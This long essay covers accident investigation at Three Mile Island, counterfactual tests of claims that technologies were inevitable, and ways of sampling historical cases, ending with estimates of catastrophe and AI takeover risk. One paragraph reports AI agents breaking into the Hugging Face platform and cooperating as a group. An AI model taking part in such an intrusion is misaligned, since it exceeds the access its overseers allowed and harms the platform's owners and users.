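The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, and the relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have. The valve then stuck open for more than two hours, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically to replace the lost water.

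The operator-error account of Three Mile Island is accurate but incomplete. President Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but it also asked why they hadn't.

| What the operators did | How it looks afterwards | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Left the stuck valve leaking for over two hours | They ignored a leak | A light had gone out, which showed only that the signal to close had been sent |
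| Cut back the emergency cooling | They starved the core | A gauge showed the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, filling with water, and no gauge showed the water level in the reactor itself |
| Discounted the heat in the pipe below the valve | They missed the decisive clue | The valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot |
| Missed other warnings | They weren't paying attention | More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the gauges for the tank that caught the leak were behind the main panels |

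The light was itself a remedy. The plant's owner had added it after the same valve failed to close a year earlier.

The operators' goals conflicted too. Their training had stressed that they must never let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure and might damage the pipes. Keeping the emergency pumps on seemed likely to fill it. In most situations they would have been right to cut back, since a rising level in the pressuriser normally means that the reactor has plenty of water. But that rule fails when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, and their training had not prepared them for this. Water then flows towards the opening while steam forms in the reactor, so the gauge reading rises as the core dries out.

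Other people did know about it. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, the manufacturer's engineer who wrote the warning after Davis-Besse asked for clear instructions to operators. Colleagues worried that the new instructions might cause the overfilling that operators were trained to avoid, and the question was still unresolved when the valve stuck.

Each account yields a different precedent. Someone who stops at operator error might conclude that dangerous systems need more automation and fewer operators, or stricter operators. The fuller account suggests that operators can't supervise a system whose displays don't show its real state, and that other companies can't learn from a near miss if the warning isn't shared. People debating human oversight of AI could cite either lesson, though the two support nearly opposite conclusions.

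### Explaining without excusing

One objection is that second stories excuse the people involved. Dekker bases his method on the *local rationality principle*, which holds that what people do makes sense to them at the time, because "otherwise they would not do it". Read strictly, this is true of almost any deliberate act, including fraud, so it can't be used to distinguish an honest mistake from wrongdoing.

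Three Mile Island involved both honest error and deliberate deception. During the accident, operators misread the pressuriser. Before it, staff at the same reactor had falsified tests of how fast the cooling system leaked, and in 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the tests and did not contest six others. An honest result could have forced the plant to shut down, which explains the falsification but does not excuse it. Both groups had reasons for what they did, but only the staff who faked the tests knew they were misleading someone.

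Some individuals are more dangerous than others. Cook and Woods argue that the case of a Florida surgeon who amputated the wrong leg points to a breakdown in hospital safeguards. They add in a note that, according to later reports, he had been involved in an operation on the wrong patient. In Australia, Marie Bismark and colleagues found in 2013 that 3% of doctors accounted for 49% of formal patient complaints over about a decade. Complaints aren't errors, and some specialities attract more of them, but safety researchers would miss something if they assumed there were no bad doctors.

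Defenders can answer that punishing people makes others hide what they know. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from reports and gives pilots limited protection from penalties, and in the late 1990s it received about 30,000 reports a year. Cook and Woods mention a widespread belief that medical staff report fewer than 5% of incidents to systems that are mostly compulsory and often linked to punishment. The aviation system excludes accidents and protects people only in certain circumstances, so a society can learn from confidential reports and still use the courts for deliberate harm.

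### Second stories also start from the ending

Investigators who look for second stories, the organisational causes behind an operator's error, also know the outcome. They work backwards from the melted core to a confusing light and an unanswered memo, just as other investigators work backwards to a careless operator. Many organisations have confusing displays and unanswered memos but never have a meltdown. The engineer's warning, like Lucy Deane's report on asbestos, stands out because events proved it right.

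In *Warp factor*, Booth (2012) argues that investigators can never eliminate hindsight bias, even when they sincerely believe they have. He saw it in the inquiry into the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Dekker concedes much of this, and calls any reconstruction "a fictional story, an approximation" that new evidence may change. He asks investigators to leave a trail from the evidence to each conclusion so that others can dispute it. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them. A more direct check would be to copy Caplan's design and have some reviewers judge the record of the days before the accident without knowing which day, if any, ended badly.

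Investigators' theories also affect what they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. They classed the models in all eight as complex linear, meaning that several chains of causes combine to produce the accident. The manuals generally told investigators to consider people, technology, organisation and information. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its model, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix. Investigators who use second stories or CAST also have a model, which leads them towards organisational causes. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that even a major accident may fail to overturn a theory of safety, because people afterwards interpret the accident to fit what they already believed.

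The questions investigators ask matter as much as the accident model they use. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while the evaluation group METR studied how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. Readers will tend to draw lessons about containment from OpenAI's report and about the behaviour of groups of agents from METR's study, although both concern the same few days in July.

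Two investigators who use different accident models can both be right about what they found, and a claim such as "the light didn't show the valve's position" is true under any model. The difference between models becomes a problem when someone calls one finding *the* cause, or *the* lesson, of an accident.

### Evidence that investigations improve safety

There is very little evidence that looking for second stories or using CAST leads to fewer accidents than older methods. Nobody seems to have run a trial that assigned some hospitals or airlines to one method and some to another. Comparisons are mostly based on how many causes or recommendations each method produces, and producing more of them doesn't necessarily make a plant safer.

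The response to an investigation may matter more than the investigation itself. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg (2010) found that investigators' choice of remedies depends on much besides the causes they identify. Margaryan notes that many organisations investigate an incident, circulate the findings and stop there, as if reading about a mistake were enough to change how people work. In *Accident investigation*, Dien describes safety results that have hardly changed for several years and asks whether prevention needs new approaches.

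In 2017 Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations carried out over eight years at one American medical centre. The investigations were supposed to find root causes in the system, so the staff had accepted at least part of the argument against blaming individuals. Yet training, which is what a first story would recommend, was among the most common remedies, along with changes to a process and reminders of existing policy. Several kinds of accident kept recurring.

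The nuclear industry looks more encouraging. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies reviewed their control rooms, trained operators on realistic simulators, rewrote emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms before diagnosing the fault, and set up an institute to share reports of near misses. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. These reforms follow closely from the fuller account of the accident, but over the same period owners also had strong financial reasons to avoid shutdowns, equipment improved, and regulators became stricter. The industry might have become safer after almost any serious investigation, because the accident had frightened everyone involved.

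## Testing claims of inevitability with counterfactuals

The suggestion that reactors would have become safer after almost any serious investigation is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some earlier condition had been different. "It was bound to happen" is also a counterfactual, although it sounds like a description of the past. It means that the technology would still have arrived if its inventors had died young, the war had ended sooner, or the money had gone elsewhere.

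People claim that the development of AI is inevitable. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, an automation startup, wrote that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged". They think people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides now.

### Why inevitability needs evidence

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test whether one thing caused another. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred, or they can look for similar real cases in which the cause was absent. A historian with one case must do at least one of these, because a single case has too few degrees of freedom to test even one explanation (the number of cases, minus the number of explanations, minus one,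 is −1).

Comparing real cases doesn't avoid counterfactuals. Suppose someone attributes the closure of Italy's reactors to the 1987 vote, because France held no such vote and kept its reactors. That argument assumes that the other influences on French policy, such as the country's lack of oil, would have been much the same if France had voted. Fearon shows that statistical studies of many cases depend on the same kind of assumption. He gives no firm answer on whether imagined cases can settle a causal question, and asks only that researchers make their counterfactuals explicit and defend them.

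Showing that a technology was inevitable is harder than showing what caused it, because the technology must still appear under every plausible change to history, not just one. A single convincing alternative history without the technology refutes the claim. A more useful claim is that the technology would have appeared in most plausible histories, but this needs a starting point and a deadline. The atomic bomb may have been very likely by 2000 given what physicists knew in 1939, but unlikely by 1945 given what they knew in 1930.

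### Criteria for a sound counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals. Most of the technological examples here are new.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and what follows | "Without the Cold War there would be no internet" is too vague. "If the Pentagon had refused to fund the ARPANET, no network would have linked American universities by 1975" is clear enough to assess |
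| Logical consistency | The change must not undermine the reasoning that links it to the outcome | "Without railways, Americans would have invented cars sooner" may fail |
| Historical consistency, or the *minimal-rewrite rule* | Alter as few known facts as possible | Alexander Fleming disinfecting the dish in which he found penicillin passes; Napoleon with missiles fails |
| Theoretical consistency | Agree with established theory | "If the *Hindenburg* had been full of helium, its gas would not have burned" agrees with chemistry |
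| Statistical consistency | Agree with established statistical patterns | "If factories had made twice as many solar panels by 2000, panels would have cost about 20% less" fits past price falls |
| Projectability | Have implications that someone can check elsewhere | "Without cheap coal, Britain would have adopted steam engines later" implies late adoption wherever coal was expensive |

The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in 1964 that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways, partly because people would have had a reason to invent the car earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to invent cars fifty years early would also have invented railways.

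Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, thinks this objection is too demanding. If a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and now has 4,000, we can still say that if it had 8,000 now, it would have 16,000 in an hour, even though it could not have reached 8,000 by now. On this view, we could suppose that Congress had banned railways in 1830. Inventors would be as capable as before, so early cars would no longer contradict the premise. That seems right, but a ban and a failure to invent railways are different counterfactuals with different answers, so Fogel's readers need to know which one he meant. Elster wanted a point in real history from which America could have reached 1890 without railways. A passage quoted on nLab, a research wiki, calls tracing that whole path "a huge task".

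Virmajoki also rejects the minimal-rewrite rule as a universal requirement, since a far-fetched change can still identify a real cause. But he accepts it when the purpose is to show that events could easily have gone another way, as it is when someone disputes inevitability. There is also a statistical reason for the rule. *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, a 2007 paper on counterfactual inference, warns that answers about situations far from the data depend more on the model's assumptions than on evidence. A straight line and a curve may fit twenty years of research budgets equally well but give very different predictions for a budget ten times larger than any on record.

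Another problem is that a counterfactual with many steps can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. One example is the claim that Germany would have had an atomic bomb by 1945 if Hitler had not driven out Jewish physicists. The physicists would have had to stay, agree to work on a weapon, calculate correctly how much uranium it needed, persuade the government to pay, and build the factories under Allied bombing. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. That makes this alternative unlikely, but it doesn't make what happened inevitable, because the real sequence also had many steps.

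Finally, a technology that began with an accident might have arrived without it. A stray mould in 1928 led Fleming to penicillin, but he didn't turn it into a usable drug. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain did that around 1940, when they were also considering other antibacterial substances made by microbes. In 1943 another laboratory found streptomycin by screening microbes from soil. Without Fleming's mould, doctors might still have had antibiotics, but a few years later and starting with a different one.

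### How experts judge alternative histories

The six criteria leave room for bias, because people disagree about which theories are established. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that experts who believed in a general law, such as that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war, tended to reject scenarios that contradicted it, such as the Cuban missile crisis ending in war. Experts with a strong preference for definite answers also tended to reject such scenarios.

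Tetlock identified three ways experts reject an unwelcome scenario. They can deny that the change was possible, deny that it would have led to the result, or argue that events would soon have returned to their original course. Experts used the last defence most and the first least, and committed experts used all three more than others did.

Rejecting such scenarios can be reasonable, since someone with good independent evidence that deterrence works should doubt stories in which it fails. Rejecting them out of a preference for definite answers is harder to defend, because that preference is not evidence about what happened in October 1962.

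Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts who considered alternative outcomes in detail judged them more likely. They asked experts for the chance that the missile crisis would end peacefully and the chance that it would end more violently. Some experts first broke down the violent endings by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean, whether more than 100 people died, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons, which is called *unpacking*. These experts' probabilities for peaceful and violent endings added up to more than one, although the true total can't exceed one. Tetlock and Lebow found a similar effect when they asked about the rise of Western power.

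Suppose a historian puts the chance of a peaceful ending at 70% and of all other endings at 30%. She then considers four violent endings one by one and gives each 15%, so the total becomes 130%. Dividing everything by 1.3 to bring the total back to 100% would lower the chance of peace to 54%. But the exercise doesn't show that 54% is closer to the truth than 70%, since each violent ending may have seemed likelier simply because she had been thinking about it.

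Counterfactual exercises can therefore replace one bias with another. Someone who sees the past as inevitable may become more accurate after unpacking, while someone already open to alternatives may overshoot. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the more open-minded experts were more prone to give probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. The students who struggled to list ten other endings to the Gurkha war instead became surer of the ending they knew. Perhaps the results differed because the students had to invent their alternatives, whereas Tetlock and Lebow supplied them to their participants. Asking for all the probabilities together and requiring them to add up to 100% prevents this error, but people can still give too much weight to a good story.

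### Discoveries made more than once

The best general evidence for inevitability is that different people often make the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, found by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, found by Darwin and Wallace. Mechanize's founders make the same argument, pointing out that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult separately found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day.

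In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of these would have been made by others too if rivals had not abandoned their work once somebody published. That must often be true. But if both multiple and single discoveries count in favour of the theory, it is hard to see what could count against it.

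Ogburn and Thomas also selected on the dependent variable, since they looked for multiples. A discovery made only once has no second claimant and no priority dispute to attract historians, and a possible discovery that nobody has made leaves no record.

We can estimate how many are missing if we assume that discoveries are spread by chance. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that such figures look like the result of many people reaching blindly for apples on the same tree. If each possible discovery has an average of $\mu$ discoverers in some period, the chance that exactly $k$ people make it is

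$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two is then $\mu/3$. Since 51/179 is 0.285, $\mu$ is about 0.85. During the period, 43% of the possible discoveries are therefore made by nobody, 36% by one person, and 21% by two or more. Single discoveries are about 63% of all those made, which is the opposite of Merton's view, although he could reply that other people would have made many of them too if the first discoverer had not published.

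The estimate is rough, partly because some discoveries are much easier than others. A discovery with three claimants is also probably more likely to get into a historian's list than one with two, and if so, the true value of $\mu$ is even lower. Possibilities missed in one period may be found in the next, so the 43% includes delays as well as permanent misses.

The dates of multiple discoveries help show how long a discovery would have been delayed without the person credited with it. If Bell had never lived, Gray, who filed at the patent office within hours of him, would have had a telephone at about the same time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone understood their importance until three botanists reached similar results in 1900. Mendel's laws would probably have been found without him, but perhaps not for another 34 years.

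People who independently make the same discovery also tend to share a history. Hall and Héroult had both learned the same chemistry and could both get electricity from the new dynamos. Their separate discoveries are good evidence that neither man was essential, but they don't show that the chemistry and the dynamos were inevitable. To test that, we would need to compare societies that developed separately, and there are few of them. People in the Americas invented farming and writing without help from Eurasia. People in ancient Mexico also put wheels on toys but apparently never on carts, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull them.

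### Path dependence and lock-in

The main evidence against inevitability concerns the form that technologies take. A process is *path dependent* if its result depends on the order of earlier events, including minor ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model in 1989. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Two new technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Half the buyers naturally prefer A by 2.5 units of benefit, and the other half prefer B by the same amount.
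2. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Every earlier adopter adds 1 unit, perhaps because engineers learn from experience or more people can repair it.
3. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes whatever is best at that moment.
4. At first everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a running count of coin tosses.
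5. Once A is ahead by three, it offers B's natural supporters 3 extra units, which outweighs their preference of 2.5. Everyone then buys A, and its lead grows for ever. The same happens in reverse if B gets ahead by three.

This *lock-in* takes nine buyers on average, and each technology wins half the time. An observer who knew everything about both technologies could predict that one of them would take the whole market, but not which one. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value for later buyers, each technology would keep about half the market.

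The winning technology can also be the worse one. Arthur gives an example in which A is worth 10 to its first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. Because nobody adopts B, nobody sees that it would have been worth 16 after four adoptions, compared with 14 for A.

Paul David's favourite example was the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he argued that its makers arranged the keys in the 1870s partly to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned that layout, and offices bought the machines typists knew. When August Dvorak patented a supposedly much faster keyboard in 1936, hardly anyone switched. David cited US Navy tests in which the gain in speed paid for retraining within days.

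Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy tests badly designed and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists on his keyboard, and later work suggested a gain of at most a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to Arthur's model more generally, arguing that if B were much better in the long run, its owner could profit by selling it cheaply to the first few buyers. Lasting lock-in to a much worse technology should therefore be rare, unless nobody owns the better one or nobody knows that it is better.

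Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that settling on QWERTY caused little waste. But their criticism doesn't show that QWERTY was inevitable. If dozens of layouts are about equally good, inventors had no reason to converge on QWERTY, so its exact form is still an accident of history.

Robin Cowan's study of nuclear power (1990) is a stronger case because the alternatives were built. Most of the world's reactors are cooled by ordinary water. Cowan traces this to the US Navy, which chose water cooling for submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity. American companies therefore had a head start when governments began to subsidise power stations, and they sold the design abroad. Canada developed heavy-water reactors, while Britain and France began with gas-cooled ones. France switched to the American type around 1970.

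Cowan argues that ordinary water may not have been the best choice for reactors, but this is hard to test. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors were notoriously late and expensive, which counts against them, but we don't know how they would have done if the industry had built hundreds of them. His evidence that the outcome depended on the submarine programme is much stronger than his evidence that it was a mistake.

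### Whether the atomic bomb was inevitable

"Was it inevitable?" combines three questions: whether a technology would have been invented at all, when, and in what form. For the atomic bomb, the three answers differ. Records from before 1942 are the best evidence because nobody writing them knew the bomb would work.

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a British audience that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilárd read a report of the speech and soon conceived of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that releases energy also releases neutrons that set off others. He filed a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Uranium fission was discovered four years later. In 1939 Niels Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235, but he thought it impractical to separate enough for a bomb.

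Rutherford's and Bohr's doubts show that the bomb was hard to foresee, but not that it was avoidable, because uranium's properties didn't depend on what physicists knew about them. Concluding from those doubts that the bomb was avoidable would be the opposite mistake to creeping determinism.

By the end of 1941, people in at least five countries had worked towards a chain reaction or proposed a weapon.

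| Country | Before 1942 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| France | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team measured the neutrons from fission and filed a patent on a uranium explosive in May 1939 | The German invasion of 1940 ended the work |
| Britain | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum on a uranium-235 bomb in March 1940; an official committee judged it feasible in July 1941 | Joined the American project, then tested its own bomb in 1952 |
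| Germany | The army organised uranium research from September 1939 | The army decided in 1942 that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war |
| Soviet Union | Two physicists in Kharkov proposed a uranium bomb in 1940, and senior scientists dismissed it | Tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949 |
| United States | Szilárd, Enrico Fermi and others worked on chain reactions from 1939 | Tested a bomb in July 1945 |

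The atomic bomb would almost certainly have been invented once chemists had discovered fission. Teams in Paris and New York separately found in the spring of 1939 that fission releases spare neutrons, so no single physicist was essential. To prevent the bomb, every government able to build one would have had to keep choosing not to for decades, while power reactors made plutonium easier to get. This is good support for a limited version of the Mechanize claim. But fewer of the attempts in the table were independent than it suggests. The Soviet effort relied on spies and on the knowledge that an American bomb had worked, and Britain's own bomb came from scientists who had been at Los Alamos.

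The date of fission's discovery was much less certain than the discovery itself. In the mid-1930s Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and probably caused fission without noticing. In one experiment they covered the uranium with aluminium foil, which stopped the fragments from reaching the detector. Leaving off the foil would have been a very small change, but it might have revealed fission about four years early, in time for governments to start building bombs before the war.

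It is just as easy to imagine the bomb coming later. Frisch and Peierls calculated that it needed only about 600 grams of uranium-235, when a bare sphere needs around 50 kilograms. Their mistake made the project look far easier than it was and helped persuade the British government, whose 1941 report in turn helped persuade the Americans. A correct calculation might have looked discouraging. In Germany, an army report in early 1942 put the figure at 10 to 100 kilograms, although Werner Heisenberg at first guessed about a tonne when he heard about Hiroshima in captivity. Poor estimates therefore only partly explain Germany's failure. The army also doubted that industry could produce the material during the war.

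Without the war, the American government would have had little reason to pay for a weapon as expensive and uncertain as the atomic bomb. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and took almost six years, even with people who had already helped build one. A peacetime government starting in 1946 without that experience would probably not have tested a bomb before the mid-1950s. This is a guess from one comparison, and an arms race could have shortened the delay.

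Physics left the designers of atomic bombs few options. The first bombs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all used plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But the circumstances in which the bomb arrived depended heavily on the date. If the Manhattan Project had run a year late, the Second World War would almost certainly have ended without the bomb, and no atomic bomb would have destroyed Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Governments might then have negotiated over a weapon that nobody had used and on which no country had a monopoly. Whether they would have controlled it any better is far harder to say, because that counterfactual needs many more steps than one that changes a single detail of an experiment.

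## Building less biased sets of cases

A historian can spend years working out how easily the atomic bomb could have come earlier or later, and the result covers only one technology. Estimating how often feared technologies do harm, or how often governments give up a weapon, requires many cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. Nobody seems to have assembled such a set for technology in general, though several people have assembled parts of one.

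### A sampling procedure

Suppose someone wants to know how often regulators approve a food additive and later regret it. The steps for finding out are the same for bigger technologies, but each is harder.

1. State the question so precisely that a stranger could answer it. "Are new additives dangerous?" is too vague. "Of the additives a country approved between 1960 and 1980, what share did it ban on safety grounds within 40 years?" fixes the unit, the outcome and the period.
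2. Fix the sampling frame before looking at any outcomes. The best frames are lists that somebody made at the time for another purpose. A clerk who kept the register of approvals in 1965 couldn't know which additives would cause trouble. A register also supplies the negative cases, which nobody would think of unaided.
3. Take every case in the frame, or let a random number generator pick. The two citation rates in the odds formula are then equal, and the expected share is correct.
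4. Write the coding rules, and try them on a few cases outside the sample. Does a voluntary withdrawal count as a ban? It is better to decide this before anyone knows which answer helps their argument.
5. Have two people code every case separately and report how often they agreed. If possible, one person should describe the early evidence from documents written before the outcome, and someone else should code the outcome, to limit hindsight bias.
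6. Publish every case, including the excluded and undecided ones, with reasons. Hansen and Tickner did this with their 88 alleged false alarms, so critics can recode them.
7. Repeat the count with other reasonable reference classes, such as pesticides or medicines, and report all the results.

Random samples don't need to be huge. If 15 of 50 randomly chosen additives were later banned, the true share banned is probably between 19% and 44%. With 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. But a larger sample won't correct for bias in the list it is drawn from.

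People who want to study disasters can include all of them and sample the other cases at random, provided they know how many other cases exist. Suppose 20 of 420 additives drew early complaints. An investigator studies all 20 and finds that 8 were banned, then draws 40 of the other 400 at random and finds one ban. Each of those 40 represents ten additives, so the estimate is 8 + 10 = 18 bans out of 420, or 4.3%. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 9 out of 60, or 15%.

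Agreement between coders also needs a correction, because two people who both answer "no harm" nearly every time will mostly agree by luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each coder finds harm in 10% of cases, chance alone gives 82% agreement. Actual agreement of 90% then yields a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than luck.

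### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

Two attempts to answer the same question show how the choice of sampling frame affects the results. AI Impacts searched the history of other technologies for sudden leaps past the earlier rate of improvement, to learn whether AI might make one too.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its earlier trend. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. A jump is *large* if it is at least 100 years. It is *robust* if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

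Of the 38 trends the group examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The causes of these jumps include nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the George Washington Bridge.

To find candidates, the researchers posted questions on Facebook and Quora asking for examples of jumps, searched Google for images of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of between $50 and $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. They collected around 90 suggestions, then chose among them partly by how likely a jump seemed and how easily they could find data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the aim was to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, and warns that the set is probably "heavily skewed" towards such jumps. AI Impacts says the 32% could "at best" inform an upper bound on the rate for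 an arbitrary trend.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed to the AI Impacts work, tried to estimate how often ordinary technologies have jumps. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, reasoning that its editors weren't thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the jumps "big", so 24% of the 50 technologies had a big jump by his count.

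| | AI Impacts | Sempere |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Suggestions of possible jumps | A general history of technology |
| Unit | 38 trends in 21 areas | 50 technologies |
| Test | At least 100 years ahead of a clear trend | His judgment that progress was unusually fast |
| Evidence | Historical measurements | Mostly encyclopedia articles |
| Result | 32% | 24%, or 8% on AI Impacts' definition |

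Sempere got the 8% by guessing that a third of his 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50. AI Impacts had investigated eight of his technologies, which allows a small check on that guess. He had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in three. Three sevenths of his 12 is about five, or 10% of the 50.

The definition accounts for the whole drop from 24% to 8%, a factor of three. With the definition held roughly fixed, 32% is still four times 8%, and most of that gap is probably due to selection. By the odds formula, a trend with a large jump was about five times as likely to get into AI Impacts' set as one without. Sempere's looser definition raised his figure to 24%, close enough to 32% to make selection look unimportant. With only 50 cases, the difference between 24% and 32% could also be chance.

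AI Impacts and Sempere also counted different units. AI Impacts counted trends, and one event can cause jumps in several of them. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, is a jump in three separate measures of the tallest structure. Counting by area is closer to what Sempere did. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in nine of the 21 areas, so counting this way raises the share from 32% to 43% and widens the gap.

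Both teams' coding can be disputed. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing exponentially. If their growth was already accelerating towards a limit, as seems likely from the data, it was 11 to 13 years ahead. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram, but showed no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. Sempere counts the printing press as a big jump. AI Impacts also measured a jump in book production after the press, but didn't class it as robust because the earlier trend was too erratic.

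Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, observes that famous inventions often produced no jump in the data. Penicillin caused no abrupt drop in deaths from syphilis, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been a smaller jump than two obscure earlier gins. Fame and jumps are therefore less closely linked than one might fear, which makes Sempere's use of Wikipedia as a sampling frame somewhat less worrying. But Wikipedia's editors could only list technologies they had heard of, and a technology that leapt ahead of its rivals is easier to hear about.

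Researchers also reuse skewed sets of cases. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its historical cases came largely from the AI Impacts list, so it included few technologies that developed smoothly.

### Covering a whole domain

Some researchers have avoided sampling by using every record in a large archive. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, started with the 5.1 million US utility patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Examiners had classified each patent under both an American and an international system. For each of the 283,824 pairs of an American and an international class, the team counted the patents that belonged to both.

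They kept a pairing only if it held more patents than expected by chance. For example, they excluded the pairing of image projectors and electrical switchboards because it held only two patents, fewer than the nine or so expected. They assigned each patent to its largest pairing and dropped pairings with fewer than 100 patents. This left 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the patents.

They then estimated how fast each technology improves. Measurements of performance over time existed for only 30 technologies. Among those, patents in faster-improving fields tended to be more central in the citation network. The team fitted a formula to this relationship and used it to estimate improvement rates for all 1,757 technologies.

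The average improvement rate was 19% a year, and 83% of technologies improved by less than 25% a year. Computer chips, whose steady progress is known as Moore's law, improve by an estimated 36.5% a year, and only 201 technologies (11%) improve faster. A writer who treats this well-known trend as typical will expect too much of most other technologies.

Patents are a good sampling frame in one respect, because inventors file before anyone knows whether the product will sell. But they leave out inventions that people kept secret or never bothered to patent. The estimates for the 20 fastest technologies are also hard to check. All 20 involve software, and the team says people have rarely measured performance in that field over long periods.

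The approach can't find jumps either, since it assumes that each technology improves at a steady rate. But it shows that measuring jumps in years is a problem, because a count of 100-year jumps will nearly always favour slow technologies. A technology improving by 2% a year needs a sudden sevenfold gain to get 100 years ahead, while one improving as fast as computer chips would need a gain of more than ten trillion times.

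In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt tried to cover a different domain, large losses of human life. He wrote a program to collect Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, then divided each death toll by the world population at the time. Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year for such an event. He found that the chance of a catastrophe falls roughly in proportion to its severity, so one that kills 10% of humanity has a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 5% in 25 years.

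A high threshold helps, since a chronicler is less likely to miss several million deaths than a village fire, but it doesn't remove the problem. The recorded rate rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, even famine, which better farming should have reduced. Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely the reason. The 10% figure is also less certain than the 1% figure. At 0.2% a year, we'd expect only about one such event since 1500, and a single event is consistent with rates from about 0.005% to 1% a year.

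He argues that the mere presence of a new technology can't put the risk far above the base rate, because many technologies have appeared and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. That argument depends on how deaths are classified, since it attributes all the deaths of the Second World War to war and none to aircraft or artillery.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made what may be the first attempt to collect reference classes for the danger from superhuman AI. These are his average estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years, depending on what one compares such an AI to:

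| Reference class | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Species that met a much more capable species | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Today's AI systems | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

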